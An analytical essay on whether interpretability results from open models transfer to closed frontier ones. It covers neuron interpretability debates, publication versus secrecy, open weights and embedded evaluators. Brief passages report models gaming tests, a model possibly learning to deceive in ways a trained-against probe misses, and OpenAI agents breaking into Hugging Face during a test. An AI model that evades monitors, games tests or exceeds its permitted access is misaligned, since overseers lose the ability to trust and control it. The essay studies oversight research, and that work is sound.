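A finding about "layer 9, head 6" describes only one model. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 6 to do the same job in another model, even one with the same design and training data. A claim such as "heads that copy the right name appear about two-thirds of the way through the model" could hold for other models, and it would be wrong if the heads appeared at a different depth.

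### Reasons to expect transfer

As far as outsiders know, most open and closed language models are transformers, which alternate attention and MLP layers, and all of them learn mainly by predicting the next token. Because they use similar parts for the same task, they may well arrive at similar solutions. The best-supported case is induction heads, which continue repeated text. Trott counts four of his five kinds of correspondence for them, all but the configurational. He thinks they recur because repetition is common in text, so copying directly helps prediction. Researchers also defined induction heads by what they do with tokens, rather than starting from an abstract human concept and looking for it in the model.

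He tested his framework on something even simpler, the "1-back" head, which attends mostly to the previous token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, he scored each head $h$ by

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the head scores 0.8. Trott computed these scores on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. His models were Pythia in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. He looked at 16 checkpoints of each of the 36 models, using a laptop.

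Heads with strong 1-back attention emerged around step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher scores. The heads' positions transferred much less well than their timing, varying considerably between seeds and even more between sizes.

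Trott acknowledges that he chose the easiest possible case for finding agreement, since the 36 models share a design and a training set. An attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show what a head does. His positional results changed when he used a different score, but his developmental results did not. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has about 6,800 times as many parameters as the largest model he tested. Still, if a simple head had formed at different points in training even across these models, there would be little reason to expect Pythia and Claude to match.

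Trott also mentions the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models come to represent the world in more similar ways as they get larger and see more data. If it is right, findings from a large open model should transfer to a closed one better than findings from Pythia would, and transfer should get easier as both open and closed models improve.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. If that is right, researchers can find an open model with most of the abilities that frontier models had a few months earlier.

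### Reasons to doubt it

The four-month gap is between the best open and closed models, but most interpretability research doesn't use the best open models. Running Kimi K3 takes dozens of data-centre chips, so university groups mostly work with models at least a hundred times smaller, and often with old ones. Trott's 2025 experiment used models from 2023. A 2026 study of GPT-2 uses a model seven years behind the frontier.

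In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability has had little practical effect partly because much of the research uses simplified tasks and small models. Many mechanistic studies also explain only a single next token, while a real user receives a long reply. The researchers accept that such settings are useful as controlled testbeds but warn that the insights may not transfer. They criticize many papers for not checking whether a result holds across architectures, datasets and tasks. They also note that worries about powerful frontier models motivate much of the work, yet most of its methods need weights that the owners of those models keep private.

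Their position paper does not count how many findings failed to transfer. Nobody outside the laboratories could make that count for closed models, because it would require repeating each experiment on a closed model. The complaint is plausible mainly because findings sometimes fail to transfer between open models. In the Jacobian-lens work, for example, two of the nine experiments that Nanda's team tried on Qwen failed outright.

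Undisclosed differences in design and training are another problem. Outside researchers can find an open model with apparently similar abilities to a closed one, but they can't match the closed model's architecture or data, because the developer doesn't publish them. Small changes in design can greatly affect how easy a model is to interpret. Researchers at Goodfire recently retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the field's standard subject in its early years, with a few ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training images. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but by the company's own assessment, 99% to 100% of those in the new version were.

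Some behaviours also appear only in stronger models. For example, researchers found signs of test-gaming in two very large open models but not in smaller ones. A probe for this behaviour can't transfer from a model that doesn't show it. However, the two large models were open-weight, so the obstacle to studying test recognition in them was the hardware required rather than access to the weights.

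The text that researchers use can also limit whether their findings transfer to other models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used to reach its conclusions about language models, and suggested trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request because people worry about frontier models mostly for what they might do in unusual situations, and an explanation that fits ordinary web text may fail on a jailbreak in the same model.

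### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

An argument that began in October 2026 over single neurons, the internal units of an MLP, involves most of these problems. Researchers had largely given up on explaining models neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

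In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that it was mostly a mistake to see individual neurons as unreadable, a view he helped establish. His most famous example of an unreadable neuron was one in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked at the images again, he saw a detector for V-shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

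He thinks that most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then learns others related to it. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. He also found that in the best-known circuit showing superposition, where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, no later neurons read the combination back out. It was the only such circuit he had ever seen, and to his knowledge nobody has published another.

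The essay was popular partly because of its numbers. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them interpretable. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, with different effects, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of these poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

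### Why the percentages are not like for like

| When | Model | What was in the count | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's short explanation captures over half the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

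The blogger thezvi points out that the rise in interpretable LLM neurons from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2019, so its jump from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard for what counts as interpretable.

The 2023 standard was strict. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than 50% of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A neuron can fail this test even when its strongest activations all concern one topic. For example, out of 1,000 tokens, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on the ten that concern ships, 2 on 400 miscellaneous tokens, and 0 on the rest. An explanation that identifies the ship tokens perfectly and predicts the average for the others captures only about 47% of the variance, because the weak activations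 are so numerous.

The size of the sample matters less. With 500 neurons, chance alone gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, since

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04.$$

The increase from 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL to 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B involves a change in both the model and the unit counted. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Part of the increase could therefore come from counting poles, and the published figures don't show how much.

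Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts, how deep the neuron is in the model, and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and his associates. When Cammarata counts only strong activations, in small samples, he finds that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He added the rough score because early readers felt lost without a number, and he is somewhat against standardising thresholds across neurons.

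His reasons make sense for understanding one neuron, but nobody can compare two models without a common threshold. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes this as an old weakness of reading neurons directly, because lists of neurons came with no stated threshold and the readings didn't carry over from one study to the next. It proposes fixing the set of inputs, the unit and the resolution in advance, so that others can repeat the measurement on another model of the same architecture.

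The number of meanings counted per neuron also depends on how finely a method divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small conditions, then groups similar ones. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the method without its refinement step found about five groups per neuron. Cammarata might describe many of the same neurons as having one main function with offshoots.

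### What Nanda and others object to

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection is hard to answer with more examples, because a person who looks long enough for something that unites cats' faces and car fronts will often find it, and a language model asked to do the same will probably come up with something too. Cammarata's V-shape label is convincing because it predicts that new images with V-shapes should activate the neuron and round ones shouldn't, whereas a vaguer label would be hard to prove wrong.

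Nanda also worries that labelling individual neurons would leave gaps, because a danger could lie in a combination of neurons even if each one has a good label. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a harmful plan could involve more than two neurons. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. He also suggests that studying networks this way might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

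Reactions to the essay were divided, which should make outsiders cautious. Some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment, while thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers mostly thought it was fine. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells interpretability and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

### What later tests added

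On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such models divide their MLPs into many sub-networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

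These tests improve on the essay, because a description that predicts activations can be wrong. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic, and ask how many jobs a neuron does in the model's computation rather than how many meanings it has.

The companion paper's sparsity figures all come from one model. To address this, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models. It reversed the companion paper's test, fixing the acceptable rise in error at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose because the larger models have many more neurons.

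| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

Whether "neurons are sparse" transfers from small models to large ones therefore depends on the measure. The finding holds for the share of neurons used but not for the number someone would have to read to explain one prediction. Goodfire's figure also looks less typical than it did. Its test kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share under Goodfire's rule was about 18%, though this comes from an unreviewed post and inneratom-ai had not yet tested the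 90% claim. Sparsity is also different from interpretability, since a model could use 286,000 readable neurons on every token.

Other groups have found support for analysing neurons with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do, and use them for circuit tracing. Anthropic's fellowship programme produced a test based on what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has a single function.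 They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

### What old open models taught the field

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, unusual faults in its architecture made its later layers hard to read, weak tools made them look worse, and researchers mistook the result for a general fact about neural networks. They then spent years building dictionaries to solve a problem that newer models may have to a much smaller degree. Researchers usually worry that a small or old model will make interpretability look too easy because it is simpler than a frontier model, but InceptionV1 may have made it look too hard.

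The same episode is also a good reason to keep old models available. Cammarata could correct his own reading of the cat-and-car neuron because he could still inspect the network, retrain it with one thing changed, and watch the neurons develop. The GPT-2 XL figures are useful for the same reason. They separate the effect of changing the tools from the effect of changing the model, which a comparison between two different models cannot do.

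Results from neither model provide a figure for frontier models. Cammarata says that he found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3, which is some evidence that the pattern holds in larger models. But Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, and the essay only roughly summarizes those results. testingthewaters thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some of Goodfire's work applies directly to the laboratories' own models, but adds that nobody outside can know while their architectures stay private. The laboratories could find out with little compute, because reading neurons doesn't require training a dictionary first. If a developer ran the GPT-2 XL audit on its own model, with the same sampling and the same standard, outsiders could compare the result with theirs.

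## What would be lost if frontier findings and artifacts stayed private

Laboratories publish their interpretability work by choice, so a company that audited the neurons of its own model could also keep the result to itself. People who worry about this often merge three decisions, which different organisations make and which would do different damage:

- *Private findings.* Laboratories stop publishing what they learn about their closed models, such as Anthropic's evidence that Claude plans its rhymes.
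- *Private artifacts.* Laboratories stop releasing the dictionaries, trained tools and code that outsiders use on open-weight models, such as Gemma Scope 2.
- *No new open weights near the frontier.* Developers go on training strong models but stop letting people download them.

| If this happened | Work that would end | Work that would slow down | Work that would go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | Public study of what happens inside the strongest closed models | Outside work on new methods, much of which starts from a laboratory's description | Probing, patching and circuit analysis on open-weight models |
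| Private artifacts | New dictionary suites on the scale of Gemma Scope 2 | Feature and circuit work on each new model family | Work with neurons, older suites, and software from universities and non-profits |
| No new open weights near the frontier | Outside study of the internals of models with the newest abilities | Tests of whether a laboratory's method works on other strong models | Work on models that people have already downloaded, and on small fully open ones |

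Losing new open weights would hurt outside research most, because researchers need the weights to use dictionaries and test published methods. Nanda's team, for example, could test the Jacobian lens only because it had Qwen's weights. Researchers who have weights but no dictionaries can still train probes, patch activations and examine individual neurons.

No single company could cut off all public findings and artifacts. If Anthropic stopped publishing, Alibaba's weights would still be online, and Meta's turn to closed models reduced the supply of Western weights without ending it. The loss would also start small, because researchers could keep using files they had already downloaded. It would grow as the newest models' abilities moved further beyond those of the models outsiders could inspect.

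### The argument in four premises

The argument that the loss would be large rests on four claims:

1. Some findings need frontier models or frontier budgets.
2. Outsiders cannot reproduce those findings alone.
3. Outsiders do checking and development that laboratories would not do.
4. No arrangement short of publication supplies the same.

The conclusion depends on all four of these claims. If small models could teach researchers everything, secrecy about large ones would hardly matter. If outsiders could reproduce the findings, secrecy would waste time and money, but no knowledge would be lost. If laboratories did all the checking themselves, the science would continue, but the public could no longer see it. If a few trusted visitors could do the work of a whole field, laboratories could admit them and publish nothing.

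### Findings that need a frontier model

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that universities may be especially well suited to interpretability because people can improve the techniques without using the largest models. Past research mostly supports this. Researchers worked out activation patching on GPT-2 and discovered the unstable latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models that fit on one chip.

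That applies to methods, but findings about an ability need a model that has it, and smaller models may lack it, as they did with test-gaming. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so outsiders can study the same abilities after a short wait, as long as developers keep releasing strong weights and somebody outside has the chips to run them. Later open models will not, however, reveal facts about a particular closed product.

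Small budgets limit interpretability research less than they seem to. No university could have built Gemma Scope 2, but a group with one question about one layer doesn't need dictionaries totaling a trillion parameters. Outside researchers do depend on frontier labs for comprehensive suites, for findings about new abilities in the months before open models acquire them, and for findings about particular closed models, but much of the field's ordinary work requires none of these.

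### What outsiders could rebuild

Outsiders have rebuilt a good deal of the frontier labs' work. Fudan University made its own suite of sparse autoencoders for Llama, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, and Nanda's team had the Jacobian lens running on Qwen before Anthropic published the paper on it. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B would take three days on a server with eight H100s, which a well-funded department could manage. Coding agents are making this copying easier.

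Nearly all of these groups, however, started from somebody else's description. Nanda's team, for example, had a draft of the paper. Chalnev's technique, which closely resembled Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, is the clearest case of outsiders reaching a frontier method independently. It shows that good ideas also occur outside the laboratories, but it is weak evidence that outsiders would have found the rest. Other researchers also learn from a published success that an approach is worth months of their time. Some of the groups that rebuilt the methods were not typical outsiders either, since Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind and Goodfire is a company worth more than a billion dollars.

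If frontier findings stayed private, outside researchers could still invent methods, but they would work more slowly and be more likely to duplicate work. They could not learn facts about closed models at all, however skilled or well funded they were.

### Work that laboratories would leave undone

The premise about checking and development has the most evidence and the most dispute. Delaney and colleagues searched for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites, then used a program to find preprints with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the three. The search produced 80 papers, which they sorted into 11 categories:

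| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

They then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. Three areas looked likely to progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. Interpretability was not among them. It was the second-largest category, with 24% of the papers, so laboratories evidently do want to do this work, which counts against a simple version of the premise.

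The figures are rough. Delaney and colleagues corrected an early version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work well estimated that the data he saw missed about half of that work. The search also could not cover unpublished research, which companies may hold back because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

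More importantly, the study did not count outside research, so it can't show what share came from the companies. One reader thought the total was tiny compared with everything others had posted in the same period, and would not have been surprised to find more papers from outsiders on unlearning alone. Another called counting papers a poor method but thought outside work had probably produced more safety progress overall, adding that this doesn't by itself show that releasing weights was good.

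Miller and colleagues' Georgetown study found roughly 70 papers that examined the internals of eight open model families between 2019 and 2024, compared with 19 interpretability papers from the three companies over a shorter period. Both numbers are too low, the definitions differ, and company staff co-wrote some of the 70. The comparison fits the view that most interpretability work happens outside the companies, but it is too loose to establish it.

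#### Millidge's case for open models

In the essay *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that making AI systems behave as intended will take a lot of practical tinkering, which requires access to weights. He thought that people outside the large laboratories had probably already done most of the valuable alignment work. He estimated that the interpretability and alignment teams at even the largest laboratories had perhaps 50 people each, while universities and hobbyists could supply far more. He also argued that company researchers tend to try similar things because they work in large teams and follow each other closely, but conceded that they achieve more per person and exploit a successful idea much faster.

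Millidge imagines a 2019 ban on releasing any more large models, which would have left Google's BERT as the last big open language model. Much of the research on probing would have survived because it used BERT, and so would the early work on circuits in image models. The field would have lost nearly all later interpretability research on language models, including outside researchers' contributions to the first sparse dictionaries, because that research relied heavily on GPT-2 and Llama.

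This argument is persuasive about open weights but barely applies to the other two kinds of withholding, because the imaginary decree leaves laboratories free to publish. It also assumes that nobody would have adapted, but without open models, universities might have pressed for hosted access and more researchers might have joined the companies. The claim about a majority is Millidge's impression and isn't based on a count.

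Millidge's headcount argument needs updating too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large developers, and under 1% at one of them. In a company of 5,000, 5% would be 250 people across all kinds of safety work, so teams may well have outgrown Millidge's 50 while remaining a small part of the company. The review's figures leave out AI agents. If agents come to do much of the research, headcount will matter less and computing power more, which favours the laboratories.

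#### Checking other people's tools

The faults outsiders have found, such as the unstable latents and unreliable labels of SAEs, are a better argument for openness than the number of outsiders. A laboratory could have run the same tests, and Google DeepMind did publish its own disappointing results with SAEs. But a company that wants a tool for its own product can drop one that doesn't work, and has little reason to write up the failure for others. If it stopped publishing, nobody outside would hear about such failures.

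The division between laboratories and outside researchers is less sharp than it may seem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Company staff and outside researchers wrote this research agenda together. Laboratories that stopped sharing their work would also lose something, because outsiders can't correct a method they have never seen.

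### What publication can give away

Alternatives to publication are worth considering only because publication has drawbacks. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan described the main one, which is that people who understand a system better can usually improve it. Interpretability might lead directly to a better model design, inspire somebody else's design, or speed up trial and error, for instance by showing a developer whether fine-tuning had taught the model a concept.

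Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. They did know of two papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Christopher Potts of Stanford writes more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that long study of attention mechanisms has led to many fundamental improvements. He means this as a defence of the field's usefulness, but it equally supports the worry that interpretability research advances capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability helps safety and capabilities in proportion, so if past work did no harm, that may only be because the field was too weak to have much effect.

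They advise deciding case by case. A paper that finds one more circuit carries very little risk, and a paper on probing carries not much more. A basic insight into how networks compute should go first to a few trusted people, and only later, if at all, to a public forum, a preprint server or a conference. They urge caution by default because nobody can take back something posted on the internet. They also expect a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a record of safe publications is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

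Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, took a similar position that year. He supports interpretability research but wants researchers to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. He proposes that they share it freely within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use it to build stronger models. He also guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and that secrecy would hinder its growth.

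When Hobbhahn and Chan asked Nanda what he thought, he wanted a large, open field and believed that beginners in particular worried far too much about publishing. In his view, the important decision comes earlier, when a researcher chooses a project, because work too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing.

The case for secrecy also depends on who keeps the secret. Soares' network would consist of people who had promised not to push capabilities, whereas a frontier laboratory that keeps a finding private leaves it with the people who train frontier models. Secrecy might slow the laboratory's rivals a little, but it would also withhold the finding from everyone who wanted it only for safety. The worry about capabilities is a reason for restraint in using certain insights, but it gives only weak support to secrecy by the companies best placed to use them.

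Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These are strong reasons for keeping closed-model artifacts private. An SAE for Claude, for example, would show anyone who downloaded it how wide the model is. They are weaker reasons for withholding findings, since readers can learn that Claude plans rhymes without learning how Anthropic trained it. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish compared with research on attacks, which may teach adversaries how to get past a defence.

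Detectors are the hardest case. Suppose a probe flags 95 of every 100 deceptive replies, and a developer trains its model to avoid being flagged. The model might stop deceiving, or it might learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. Flags fall towards zero either way, so the probe can't show which has happened. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking a test set and would keep some detectors in reserve. They add that future models may read the papers on how people test them.

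A developer can train against its own probe whether or not anyone else knows about it, so part of this worry has little to do with publication. Publication at least lets outsiders ask whether the developer has done so. A probe for a closed model is useless to an attacker who can't read the activations. The danger is greater for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it until it passes a published probe. A laboratory could reasonably publish the method and the error rates but withhold the probe it relies on, provided someone independent has checked those rates.

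### The price of open weights

The case against open weights is more about misuse than interpretability. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on safeguards, presents both sides in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025). He says it is hard to overstate how much good these models do by making safety research possible. But nobody can recall them or monitor their use, and anyone can undo their safeguards. A search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face found about 7,000 models altered to remove their safeguards. The best methods for making safeguards last resisted a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

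Millidge made his argument conditional on open models trailing the leading laboratories by a significant margin. If they began to push the frontier, he would consider them harmful. The Chinese model Kimi K3 brought that condition into question in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how it rattled Silicon Valley by approaching American frontier performance, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the industry's letter in defence of open weights. Open models had not overtaken closed ones, so Millidge's condition still held, though by a much smaller margin than when he wrote.

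Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered his critics in a statement on 27 July. In it, Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do without releasing anything. He also fears that people will use strong models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may add to that risk. But he doubts that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, stop rivals from copying models by training on their outputs, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

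He declined to endorse two claims in the industry letter, including the claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants the question tested. Interpretability research supports the letter on a narrow point, since outsiders with access to weights have found real faults in safety tools. But those findings don't show whether safeguards on the released models themselves hold up, and Casper's figures suggest that they mostly don't.

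Amodei's proposal would not affect most of the models that university groups use, because less capable models would be exempt from the tests. It could still prevent some near-frontier releases, and a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities might be the one whose internals outside researchers most needed to study.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. Casper mentions a partial release in which the developer publishes some layers and runs the others on its own servers. Researchers could probe and patch the published layers but would have to trust the developer's service for the rest. The method also has unsolved security and efficiency problems.

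Developers might also remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked on this with Anthropic, describes training a model so that knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology sits in separate modules, which the developer deletes from the public version. The company reports that the rest of the model works as well as before and that simulated attackers could not train the knowledge back in. If that holds up, interpretability researchers would lose very little. They could study planning, deception and test recognition in the public version, though not how a model handles dangerous knowledge. These are still the company's claims about its own research, and nobody has yet reported using the method on a released frontier model.

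### Access for chosen researchers

A laboratory could let selected outsiders study a closed model's internals, either by extending Bucknall and Trager's proposed research interface to cover activations, or through a shared service like the one at Northeastern. This would be the most useful middle option for interpretability, because researchers could vary the layer, prompt and method themselves. It would also be the hardest to secure, because someone with enough activations could work out the weights.

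The law is another obstacle. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which is about studying AI systems in use, concludes that outside access would probably require safe harbours, meaning legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. Otherwise such research would have to rely on partnerships with the companies, which could choose their partners and may well prefer researchers whose questions suit them.

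### Embedded evaluators

The most developed alternative is to place outside evaluators inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges followed incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators in this way. Outside evaluators had usually seen only the finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested.

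Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, then announced on 15 October that it had started to admit six people from the non-profit METR. They have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Organisations on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in a few agreed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

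OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no veto on publication, limited redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation through Faculty, its AI business | Anthropic pays |
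| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may question |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

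Critics said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has agreed to different terms with each.

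Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can explain publicly what it was unable to examine (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to cut a finding because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

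Business ties complicate the evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this in a CNBC report published by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

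#### What they could do for interpretability

An embedded evaluator would be better than a published paper for checking claims about a single closed model. Readers can't vary the settings behind Anthropic's figures on how often Claude recognizes that it is being tested. An embedded evaluator could, and could then publish a second figure. This is a serious objection to the premise that only publication will do.

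It is far from clear that anyone will do this. The published plans of METR, Apollo and Transluce concern training, monitoring and behaviour more than the features inside a model. Only Goodfire's assignment is mainly about interpretability, and it is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will also publish its findings, so some may reach outsiders.

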